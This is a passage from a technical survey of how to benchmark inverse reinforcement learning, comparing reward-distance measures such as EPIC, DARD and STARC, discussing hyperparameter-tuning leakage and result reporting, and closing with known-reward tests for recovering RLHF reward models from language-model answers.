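Potential shaping cancels because every potential it adds to the formula appears twice with opposite signs. This is true for any transition model, so a bad model can't make two equivalent rewards look different, though it can hide a real difference. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions because its training data contain so few. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions may then appear equivalent, unless the coverage sample contains collisions.

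"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" compared DARD with EPIC in two environments: Bouncing Balls, where an agent moves to a goal while avoiding other balls, and Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. One reward was trained by regression on a shaped version of the true reward, and another on preferences between trajectories. A second regression reward was trained on shuffled data, which paired states with actions and next states from other transitions, as EPIC does. A hand-written reward returned the shaped true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000 and computed on transitions from a random policy, along with the return of a policy trained on that reward.

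| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

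The two regression rewards in Bouncing Balls are the clearest evidence against EPIC. Their policies did equally well, but EPIC gave one reward a distance of 0.014 and the other 0.690, almost the value for an unrelated reward. The main difference between the two rewards was whether the network's training data included impossible transitions.

In Reacher, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the preference reward (165) than for the regression reward (182), although the preference reward's policy returned 32.8 and the regression reward's returned 82.3. The standard errors over five runs were 3.9 and 10.8, so the gap of 17 is only about one and a half times its own standard error. It is safer to conclude that EPIC failed to separate a good reward from a bad one than that it ranked them in the wrong order. DARD did separate them, with a gap nearly five times its standard error.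 Even so, a reward with a DARD distance of 0.06 produced a policy that lost 60% of the return, so a small distance alone does not guarantee good behaviour.

Replacing the exact transition models with learned ones barely changed most distances. The exception was Reacher with an expert's transitions, where the regression reward's distance fell from 184 to 143. The learned model overestimated how far the arm would move, so its predicted positions missed the edge of the target zone, where rewards were hardest to predict.

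DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because it compares each transition with its neighbours and the subtraction leaves little except noise. Suppose a reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 across a whole maze but only 0.01 among the moves available from one spot, and the network makes random errors of about 0.02. The Pearson distance is then about 0.03 when rewards are compared across the maze, but about 0.53 when each move is compared with its neighbours.

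Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze. DARD gave a reward learned by regression a distance of 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, while EPIC gave 0.015 and 0.034. When they made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring transitions differed more, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

For the same reason, they had also lengthened Reacher's time steps and added a bonus for reaching the goal. In Bouncing Balls, they gave the networks inputs that they expected to behave badly on impossible transitions. The experiments therefore show that EPIC can fail in this way and that DARD can help, but they don't show how often either would happen in an unmodified environment.

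### How STARC works

DARD reduces the influence of impossible transitions without removing it, and its publication included no limit on regret. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that addresses both problems. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. Every member of the family has three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward, so that all versions that differ only by potential shaping or S'-redistribution become identical. The conversion must be linear.
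2. Normalise the result by dividing it by a measure of its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

The first step is what distinguishes STARC from EPIC, which treats S'-redistribution as an error. The simplest way to carry it out is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). The designer picks any policy π, such as one that acts at random, and keeps it fixed. If V is the value function of this policy under the reward R, then the canonical reward is

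C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where S' is a next state drawn from the real dynamics. The term γV(S') − V(s) is potential shaping with V as the potential. Taking the average over S' removes any S'-redistribution. The result is the advantage of action a over π's usual choice in that state.

In the two-state world, the random policy has a value of 1 in both states under the landing reward. The canonical reward is therefore 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 for "go to 2" and −0.5 for "go to 1". The choice reward gives the same numbers, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0. The network that outputs 9 on an impossible transition also gives these numbers, because the calculation never uses that output.

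EPIC is closely related. Its canonical form is exactly R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s) if V is the value function of a random policy in a world where every action sends the agent to a random state. Both methods therefore remove shaping by subtracting a value function, but EPIC's is based on these random transitions rather than the environment's own.

This also casts doubt on a shortcut in the STARC paper's appendix, which suggests computing V in a different environment where the calculation is easier. Shaping would still cancel, but transitions that are impossible in the original environment could affect V. If V were computed in the teleporting world, the network with the stray 9 would again look unrelated to the true reward.

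When the common L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is used both to normalise rewards and to measure the distance between them, the distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite rewards. Unrelated rewards are √2 (about 1.41) apart. Halving these distances makes them comparable with EPIC's.

### Upper and lower limits on regret

Let J(π) be the return of a policy under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the recovered reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

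J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

The left side is the true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so the inequality limits the loss as a share of that range. It covers any two policies, so the limit still applies if someone stops training on the recovered reward early, as long as training improved the policy under that reward.

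A distance is complete if there is a constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d. Soundness means that a small distance implies low regret, and completeness means the converse. All STARC distances have both properties, and they are zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

This follows from the geometry of the occupancy measures described in the second section. Each reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which return rises fastest. A STARC distance is proportional, within constant factors, to the angle between the directions for the true and recovered rewards. The achievable occupancy measures include a small ball. If the directions differ, two policies with occupancy measures on opposite sides of this ball have equal return under the recovered reward but different returns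 under the true reward. The difference in true return grows with the angle.

No single distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, as the previous section explained. STARC avoids this problem because each environment has its own version of the distance. In an environment where the agent's actions make no difference to its return, the distance between any two rewards is zero.

EPIC also has an upper bound on regret, and Skalse and colleagues extend it from optimal policies to any pair of policies. But the bound is proportional to the size of the true reward rather than the range of returns, and most of that size may come from parts of the reward that never affect a return.

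Suppose two rewards in the two-state world both give 1 whenever the agent lands in a state it didn't choose, which never happens. The first also gives 0.01 for landing in state 2, and the second subtracts 0.01 for it. They rank all policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance is 2. With uniform coverage of all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance is 0.01. EPIC's theorem still holds because its regret bound is about 1.8, and no policy can lose more than 0.02.

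Restricting the coverage to possible moves would raise the EPIC distance for this pair to 1. But if both rewards instead assigned 8 to a single impossible transition, that value could distort the averages EPIC uses and hide the reversal again. For example, if the transition is choosing "go to 1" in state 1 and landing in state 2, the distance is 0.004 even when the coverage includes only possible moves.

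EPIC isn't complete either, because it assigns a positive distance to the two rewards in the second section that swap two amounts but rank all policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. They conclude that significant improvements on STARC are unlikely. That holds for the guarantee, but the constants depend on the environment and may be large. Two STARC distances can still rank a set of recovered rewards differently, and neither converts directly into an expected loss.

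### How well each distance predicts regret

To see whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated many random MDPs with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and calculated how strongly each distance correlated with regret. With the L2 norm, the correlations were 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL.

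They tried 223 measures, each combining a canonical form, a way of normalising and a way of measuring distance. VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 comparisons. The other choices also mattered. Switching from the L2 norm to the L1 norm, which sums absolute values, raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. Using norms based on the largest single value with EPIC's canonical form reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. A benchmark should therefore report the norms it used as well as the name of the distance.

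In one result, a variant that needs less computation because it skips the average over next states did about as well as VAL when the norm weighted each transition by its probability. The variant doesn't remove S'-redistribution, but the weighting gives impossible transitions no influence, and Skalse and colleagues think this may have nearly the same effect.

These results are good evidence for STARC in small, random environments. But the test measured the regret of optimal policies and used randomly generated rewards. IRL algorithms make systematic errors, such as leaving a high reward in a corner that the generator policy has stopped visiting. The test doesn't show whether STARC would have the same advantage on rewards with such errors.

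### Estimating STARC from samples

Researchers can calculate STARC exactly in a small MDP, but in a large one they have to estimate V with a neural network and replace the sums with sampled transitions. The estimate needs only a simulator that produces next states, not the transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* argues that this gives up much of the advantage of a direct distance, because estimating a value function takes many iterations. Those iterations do add computation, but the policy stays fixed, so there is no exploration problem and no risk of ending up with a poor policy.

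Accuracy is a bigger concern. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between Reacher's true reward and four others, using VAL with a random policy and the L2 norm:

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second target with a lower weight | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

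The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but they place a reward that is exactly equivalent to the true one at a distance of 0.90. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. That would explain estimates that are too high, but the estimate for the negative reward is too low. A simpler explanation is that independent noise makes any two rewards look less related than they are, which moves every distance towards 1.41. An estimate of 0.90 means that the two noisy versions of the same canonical reward had a cosine similarity of only 0.6.

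In a benchmark, algorithms with good rewards would therefore all score between about 0.9 and 1.4, and small differences between them would be hard to detect. The designer should always estimate the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. If the result is far from zero, the estimate needs more samples or a better value function. Comparing the true reward with itself is not enough, because the same errors may appear on both sides and cancel.

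### Sparse samples and ranked trajectories

Later proposals address cases where the designer has less information. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* considers rewards known only for a limited set of recorded transitions, which is common even in simple environments. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

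The usual EPIC estimate sums the rewards in the sample and divides by the number of transitions that full coverage would contain, so missing rewards count as zero. The paper illustrates the effect with eight states, one action and a constant reward to which it adds random shaping. Shaping should not change a transition's canonical value. Over 1,000 trials, the standard deviation of that value was 0 when the sample was complete, 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were.

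The paper's solution is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It starts from DARD but compares each transition with the whole sample as well as with its neighbours. This leaves some shaping, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. Six of the eight terms in the final formula use only transitions of the kind in the sample. The other two pair states that may not follow each other, but they overlap with recorded transitions. SRRD is unaffected by potential shaping and comes with an upper bound on regret, though it takes more computation than EPIC for the same sample sizes.

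The main evidence for SRRD is that it measured rewards from the same agent as more similar, and rewards from different agents as more distinct, than EPIC and DARD did. The tests ranged from gridworlds to the strategy game StarCraft II. Recognising which agent produced a reward is useful, but it doesn't show how well SRRD predicts regret. Most known-reward benchmarks can also evaluate both rewards anywhere, so missing values are a smaller problem for them than unreliable ones.

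A different approach compares rankings of trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well a reward matches a person's preferences. It doesn't need a true reward, but a benchmark can use the true reward in place of the person. For each pair of trajectories, the designer checks whether the two rewards agree on which has the higher return. With P agreements and Q disagreements, the coefficient is

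(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X and Y count the pairs that are tied under only one of the two rewards. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

For example, three trajectories start in state 1 of the two-state world. The first goes to state 2 and stays there, the second switches state at every step, and the third stays in state 1. Their true returns are 2, 1.33 and 0. Under the reward of 1, 1, 0 and 3 from the second section, their returns are 4, 1.33 and 2. The two rewards rank two pairs of trajectories in the same order and one pair in the opposite order, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

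The coefficient uses only trajectories that the designer supplies, so impossible transitions don't affect it. But it doesn't reflect the size of differences, so reversing two nearly equal trajectories lowers it as much as reversing the best and the worst.

Like ERC, it depends on where the trajectories start. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for trajectories of unlimited length, shaping leaves every comparison unchanged only if the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. In the two-state world, for example, shaping reverses the ranking of switching from state 2 and staying in state 1. A benchmark should therefore compare only trajectories that start in the same state.

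Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient as an aid for people who design rewards. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the coefficient raised by 41% their success rate at choosing rewards that produced good policies. This supports using it to choose between a few candidate rewards, but the study didn't compare it with EPIC, DARD or STARC as a predictor of regret. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the work from tuning rewards to learning them. If an algorithm learns a reward by maximising the coefficient, a benchmark should score that reward on trajectories not used for learning and with at least one other measure.

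No independent comparison of these distances appears to have been published. The tests of DARD, STARC and SRRD all come from the papers that introduced them, and each method performed best overall in its own paper. Adam Gleave, the lead author of the EPIC paper, also co-wrote the STARC paper, which makes its criticism of EPIC more credible but not independent.

### Choosing a distance

The right distance depends mainly on what the designer knows about the dynamics and whether they will change.

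| Situation | Suitable distance | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics, small MDP | STARC with VAL, calculated exactly | Whether L1 and L2 give the same ranking |
| Simulator available, environment too large to solve | STARC estimated from samples, with DARD as a second measure | Distance from the true reward to a shaped copy |
| No simulator, only recorded transitions | DARD with a learned model, or SRRD if reward values are missing | Whether the recordings include rare but important events |
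| Several known test environments | STARC, calculated separately for each | The largest distance as well as the average |
| Dynamics may change in unknown ways | EPIC with broad coverage | How the recovered reward behaves on unfamiliar transitions |

STARC is the best choice for the standard benchmark, where the dynamics are fixed and written by the designer. It is also the fairest to algorithms that learn from demonstrations. Even a perfect record of a noisy expert's behaviour can't distinguish rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution, yet EPIC penalises an algorithm for recovering the wrong one.

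The answer changes if the reward has to work in an environment with different dynamics. Suppose we reverse the controls in the two-state world, so that "go to 1" leads to state 2 and "go to 2" leads to state 1. An agent optimizing the landing reward still goes to state 2, but one optimizing the choice reward now goes to state 1. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0 in the original world and 2 in the reversed one, so a benchmark that calculated it only in the original world would miss a complete failure.

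EPIC's distance of 0.71 comes from averaging over the moves possible in both worlds. The two rewards agree completely on the four moves possible in the original world and disagree completely on the four possible only in the reversed one. If the designer knows that the controls might be reversed, two separate STARC distances, one for each world, are more informative than this average. If nobody knows what might change, the average is a reasonable warning, provided that the recovered reward's values on unfamiliar transitions reflect something it has learned.

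## Running the comparison and reporting it

After choosing the environments and scores, a designer still has to make decisions that can reverse the ranking of algorithms. In a sound comparison, the designer first fixes the demonstrations, the interaction budget and the policy optimiser, then tunes every algorithm by the same rule and runs each one many times with the chosen settings. The designer also reports enough detail for a reader to tell whether a poor result came from a bad reward or a failed training run.

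### Fixing the conditions

Every algorithm should receive the same demonstrations in the same form. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices in GAIL, AIRL and similar methods. They used 11 trajectories per task and kept only every 20th state-action pair to make the tasks harder. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) kept every pair. They point out that researchers thin the data to make the task harder for behavioural cloning, and that this has little practical justification. Thinning also weakens behavioural cloning as a control in the benchmark.

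The interaction budget is the number of steps an algorithm may take in the environment. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* gives all methods the same number of steps, but a step means a move in the environment for some methods and a transition drawn from a stored dataset for others. Reports should list the two separately, because reusing stored data requires no new interaction with the environment. They should also include the steps used for tuning.

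A benchmark can use a policy optimiser both to train the generator while the algorithm learns the reward and to retrain a new policy afterwards. During reward learning, using the same optimiser for every algorithm can be unfair. AIRL's discriminator, for example, uses the probability that the current policy gives to each action. Orsini and colleagues found that this hurt performance, mainly because it works badly with soft actor-critic (SAC), an optimiser that reuses old experience. For retraining, every reward should get the same optimiser, number of steps and discount factor. The discount was one of the most important settings in their study, but it should not be tuned at this stage because a shaped reward can favour a different policy if the discount changes after learning.

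### How tuning leaks the answer

Every algorithm has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone must choose before training. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the highest return under the true reward. Hussenot and colleagues object that someone who had this reward could train a policy on it directly, so the practice uses information that the algorithm's users lack.

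This leak can make a useless algorithm look perfect. Suppose an algorithm ignores the demonstrations in the three-cell world and returns three random numbers between 0 and 1 as the reward. Going right everywhere is optimal for about 32% of such rewards, by the inequalities in the first section. A designer who tries ten seeds and keeps the one with the best true return will match the expert 98% of the time.

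Published studies have used the true reward to choose settings. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each combination of settings ten times during training and searched for the combination with the highest single evaluation, so the true reward determined both the settings and the stopping point. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (2022) chose its imitation settings by final performance, averaged over three seeds.

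Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the result. If 25 combinations all have a true score of 0.8 and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the 25 will score about 1.0 on average. Rerunning the selected combination with new seeds removes this exaggeration but not the leak.

The effect on rankings can be large. Hussenot and colleagues chose settings by true return on one task and tested them on another. These are the normalised returns on Ant, the four-legged robot, where 1 is the expert's score:

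| Task used to choose the settings | Behavioural cloning on Ant | Adversarial imitation on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.12 |

Adversarial imitation wins the comparison if the designer can use the true return on Ant to choose its settings, but loses badly if the settings come from Hopper. Even a single setting can change the result this much. In the loop-free IRL paper, one parameter sets the margin by which the value of an expert's action must exceed that of similar actions. The success rate in the smallest maze was 0.57 with a margin of 0.5, 0.98 with a margin of 1, and 0.61 with a margin of 2. The default of 1 was also best in the two larger mazes, but a user could not have learned this from the test without knowing the true success rate.

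Tuning by policy return can also remove the features that make a reward reusable. Orsini and colleagues judged every choice by the return of the policy trained alongside the discriminator. AIRL's shaping term made little difference to that return, and its use of the policy's action probabilities lowered it. Someone tuning by return alone would drop both, although, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge, AIRL's designers introduced them to recover transferable rewards.

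### Tuning without the true reward

Hussenot and colleagues tested several substitutes for the true return. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated robot tasks, using behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL. For each algorithm and task, they sampled 100 combinations of settings and ran each with five seeds. To simulate a user's search, they then drew 25 combinations at random, used a substitute measure to choose one and checked its true return.

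The best substitute was state divergence, which measures how much the distribution of states the agent visits differs from the distribution in the demonstrations. Using it to choose both the algorithm and the settings gave an average return close to the demonstrator's. On four robot-hand tasks, however, each algorithm did much worse with settings chosen by any of the substitutes than with settings chosen by true return. The usual practice of choosing settings by true return had therefore greatly overstated the performance a user could expect on those tasks.

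Action error, the average squared difference between the agent's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states, was less reliable because it ignores where the agent's actions lead. The return under the learned reward was usually even less reliable. Adversarial methods keep changing this reward during training, so a run with a higher return than another did not necessarily produce better behaviour.

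Using held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, possibly because the held-out sets were small, with five trajectories compared with 11 or 20 for training. Another possible reason is that, apart from action error for behavioural cloning, the algorithms did not directly optimise the measures used to select them, so there was less risk of overfitting.

Such measures can differ widely on the same held-out data. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, used ten held-out successful trajectories to rank 12 saved versions of a robot policy from each training run. Over eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each, the average correlation with actual success was −0.22 for action error, 0.52 for the policy's own validation loss, and 0.83 for their measure, RACE. RACE ignores small deviations of the kind that successful trajectories show in similar states. After a large deviation,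 it gives less weight to the rest of the trajectory, because the real robot would probably no longer be in those states. When the held-out trajectories came from policies instead of demonstrations, the correlation fell to −0.10 for validation loss but only to 0.79 for RACE.

Another approach is to try settings in a learned copy of the environment, as *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) does for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its model predicts rewards as well as next states, so training it requires recorded rewards, which an IRL user doesn't have. The user must also choose which dynamics model to use, and *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that choosing by validation loss gives worse results than the best available model would.

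None of these studies tests whether a substitute selects good rewards. In the experiments of McKinney and colleagues, the settings that produced the best original policies produced rewards that were worse for retraining a policy. An IRL benchmark could instead retrain a policy on each candidate reward and compare the states it visits with those in held-out demonstrations. This takes at least one training run per combination, but it uses no forbidden information and tests the reward itself. It can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour unless some of the held-out demonstrations come from different dynamics.

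A less demanding option is to tune on development tasks with known rewards, then freeze the settings for the test tasks. Hussenot and colleagues found that this worked better with more development tasks. But even when they used every other task in the suite for development, tuning by state divergence on the target task worked better.

Each algorithm should also get the same number of tuning tries. In *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021), every method, including the baselines, received 1,000 random combinations of settings per environment. The study then chose the best value of each setting separately, which is risky because settings interact. For instance, Orsini and colleagues found that some ways of regularising the discriminator worked well only when its learning rate was at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by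 Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) reports the expected performance of the best of a fixed number of random tries. Plotting this figure against the number of tries shows which algorithm suits a user who can run only ten and which needs a thousand.

### Seeds, intervals and the published AIRL scores

The *imitation* library (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) makes part of this work easier by providing modular, extensible implementations of three IRL algorithms, three imitation algorithms and one that learns from preferences. Automated tests cover 98% of its code. Such tests catch many programming errors, but they cannot establish that an algorithm recovers the right reward, and DERAIL found large differences between implementations of the same method.

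imitation publishes scores from ten runs of each algorithm on five seals tasks. On HalfCheetah, AIRL's normalised return has a mean of 0.627 and a standard deviation of 0.412. The standard error is 0.412/√10 = 0.130. For ten runs, a 95% t-interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 0.33 to 0.92. The same calculation for every task, and for the differences between AIRL and two rivals, gives:

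| Task | AIRL | AIRL minus behavioural cloning | AIRL minus GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.11) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | −0.01 (−0.15 to 0.12) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.63 (0.33 to 0.92) | −0.30 (−0.59 to 0.00) | −0.34 (−0.63 to −0.04) |
| Hopper | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.19) | −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.18) | −0.01 (−0.28 to 0.25) |
| Swimmer | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.06) | 0.13 (−0.06 to 0.31) |
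| Walker2d | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.65) | −0.50 (−0.68 to −0.31) | −0.50 (−0.69 to −0.31) |

On HalfCheetah, AIRL probably does worse than GAIL, and the interval for its gap to behavioural cloning only just excludes zero. An algorithm with a mean of 0.8 and a similar spread would be impossible to rank against AIRL there. The table has ten differences, so one or two intervals could exclude zero by chance, and only the two on Walker2d still do after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The scores therefore support the claim that AIRL's policies are worse on Walker2d, but not a complete ranking of the three algorithms. They also don't rank rewards, because behavioural cloning doesn't learn one and the summary includes no policies retrained on AIRL's rewards.

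The t-interval also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which looks doubtful on HalfCheetah. Six runs at 0.95 and four at 0.14 would produce almost exactly the published mean and standard deviation. An algorithm that fails four times in ten needs different improvements from one that is always mediocre, so a report should plot every run.

The choice of average can hide such failures. AIRL's mean over all tasks is 0.79, compared with 0.93 for behavioural cloning. Its interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, is 0.92, compared with 0.94 for behavioural cloning. Both averages are legitimate, but a user who can run the algorithm only once should care about the runs that the interquartile mean drops.

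Some of the published figures also need checking. GAIL's interquartile mean is 0.957, which is outside its stated interval of 0.965 to 0.970. DAgger, a method that asks the expert what to do in states the learner visits, has a return on HalfCheetah only 20 points above GAIL's. On the scale that fits the other three algorithms, that difference is 0.01, but DAgger's normalised score is 0.05 higher. The summary probably used different reference scores for DAgger. Readers can find such a mismatch only if a report gives raw returns as well as normalised scores.

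With AIRL's spread on HalfCheetah, five runs would give an interval of about ±0.51, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take nearly 70 runs. If a designer learns ten rewards and trains five policies on each, the 50 returns are not independent, because each group of five shares a reward. The designer should average the five returns for each reward and calculate the interval from the ten averages. It also helps to give all algorithms the same demonstrations in each run, because the designer can then compare the algorithms run by run and remove the variation that easy or hard demonstrations cause.

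### Controls for every table

Each results table should include four controls:

- **A random policy** sets the zero of the normalised scale.
- **A constant reward** measures how much the environment gives away. It should go through the same retraining as the recovered rewards.
- **Behavioural cloning** measures how far copying alone can go. In a transfer test, the cloned policy runs unchanged.
- **Retraining on the true reward** separates failures of the optimiser from failures of the reward. It needs its own runs in each changed environment.

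Suppose the expert scores 1 and a policy retrained on a recovered reward scores 0.65. If a policy trained on the true reward scores 0.70, most of the shortfall comes from the optimiser. If that policy instead scores 0.95, most of the shortfall comes from the recovered reward, which either favours worse behaviour or is harder to optimise. In either case, if a policy trained on a constant reward scores 0.60, the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm has added little.

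The designer can tell whether a recovered reward is wrong or just hard to optimise by measuring the expert's return under it. Suppose the expert earns 50 under that reward and the new policy, from the same starting states, earns 70. The optimiser has worked, but the reward scores worse behaviour higher. If the new policy earns only 30, the reward correctly scores the expert higher, but training failed to find a policy as good. Potential shaping doesn't affect this comparison over long episodes, because it shifts both returns by the same amount.

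### Four measurements and how to read them

A useful report gives four measurements for each algorithm:

1. **Return after retraining** in the original environment, with the generator's return beside it if there is one.
2. **Return after transfer**, for each changed environment separately.
3. **Reward distance**, with the name of the measure, its norm and its coverage distribution. The distances from the true reward to a shaped copy of itself and to a random reward show how to read the scale.
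4. **Cost**, including demonstrations, environment steps, computing time and the number of settings tried.

Theoretical work also evaluates behaviour and reward separately. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures imitation by the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, and reward recovery by the error in the reward's parameters.

The first three measurements can disagree, and how they disagree suggests what to check next. In this table, "high" means close to the policy trained on the true reward in the same environment.

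| Retraining | Transfer | Distance | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Small | The reward is accurate wherever the tests looked | Try another change of dynamics |
| High | High | Large | The differences are harmless, or good policies never meet them | Use a distance that ignores S'-redistribution, and block the best option |
| High | Low | Large | The reward has absorbed the old dynamics | Repeat with a state-only reward |
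| High | Low | Small | The coverage leaves out transitions that matter after the change | Add transitions from the changed environment |
| Low | Low | Small | There is a false goal outside the coverage, or the reward is hard to optimise | Measure the expert's return under the recovered reward |
| Low | Low | Large | The reward is wrong | See whether the generator at least imitates well |
| Low | High | Either | The result is noise, or the changed environment is too easy | Run more seeds and the constant-reward control |

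Two PointMaze rewards fit this table. The state-only AIRL reward had low returns and a large distance, although its generator imitated well. Mirage also had low returns, but its distance was almost zero under expert coverage.

The resources a method uses matter most when the other measurements are close. If two rewards are equally good but one took five times as many demonstrations, users who rely on human experts for demonstrations will prefer the one that took fewer, while users with a fast simulator and plenty of recordings may not care.

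### Two recent papers against this format

The loop-free IRL paper covers more of the format than most papers do. It retrains SAC policies and also compares the recovered and true rewards directly, reporting an average correlation over six tasks of 0.77 for its own method and 0.66 for AIRL. But potential shaping changes plain correlation, and the paper doesn't describe where the state-action samples came from, so their coverage is unknown.

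The paper reports running times clearly. In the smallest maze, the new method took 0.43 hours, including the time to train its starting policy model, and AIRL took 1.38 hours. AIRL also produces a policy in that time, whereas a user of the new method must still train one. All results are averages of five runs. The paper has no transfer test, and its baselines don't include behavioural cloning, a constant reward or a policy trained on the true reward. A low success rate in the largest maze could therefore be due to a poor reward or to a task that is hard to learn with SAC.

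Villin and colleagues instead make transfer the main objective. They calculate the loss under the true reward when an agent follows the best policy for the recovered reward, repeat this for every set of dynamics available, and score the recovered reward by the largest loss. The largest loss reveals failures that an average would understate. In the earlier example with destinations A, B and C, the largest loss was 5 but the average was 1.25.

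Their measure of value includes a bonus for random behaviour, so a benchmark should also report the return without it. They report that their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. Their main analysis assumes that the algorithm is given the expert's exact noise level, and an extension adds an error term for experts that break this assumption. A table built on their experiments should include an expert whose noise level differs from the one given to the algorithm, to check that the method still needs fewer demonstrations.

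## Known-reward tests on language models

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, a neural network that scores text, to people's judgements, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Outsiders can read the answers but usually can't inspect the reward model, so some researchers try to recover it with IRL. To test their methods against a known reward, they choose a reward model as the true reward and train a base language model on it to produce the expert. The IRL method receives only the answers that the base model and the expert give to the same prompts.

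Other work uses IRL to improve a language model rather than audit one. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports that training on a reward learned from demonstrations helps even after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. There is no known reward to compare the learned one against, so the gains show that it is useful but can't show whether it is correct.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats each exchange as a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action. This makes the test simpler than a gridworld in one respect, because nothing follows the answer and so there are no dynamics to get wrong. But even the 20-token answers it uses allow about 10⁹⁴ possible actions with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Nobody can list them all or calculate the best policy exactly, so every score depends on a sample of answers. The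 true reward is also a learned network with mistakes of its own, which a perfect recovery would reproduce.

### What the answers leave undetermined

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, equal to β times the KL divergence between the two models. If training reaches the optimum, the expert gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

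where π₀ is the base model, R is the true reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a maximum causal entropy expert that falls back on the base model's habits instead of choosing uniformly at random.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and β is 1. The expert gives the better answer 73% of the time, whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 0 and 1. Adding a constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so the expert's behaviour doesn't change.

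*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this formula. For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the expert and four from the base model, and learns scores that pick out the expert's answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that answer i came from the expert is exp(Rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Rⱼ) over all five answers, because π₀ and Z(x) cancel. The paper proves that even all possible comparisons of this kind would determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. As with other noisy experts, the scale is also unknown unless the auditor knows β.

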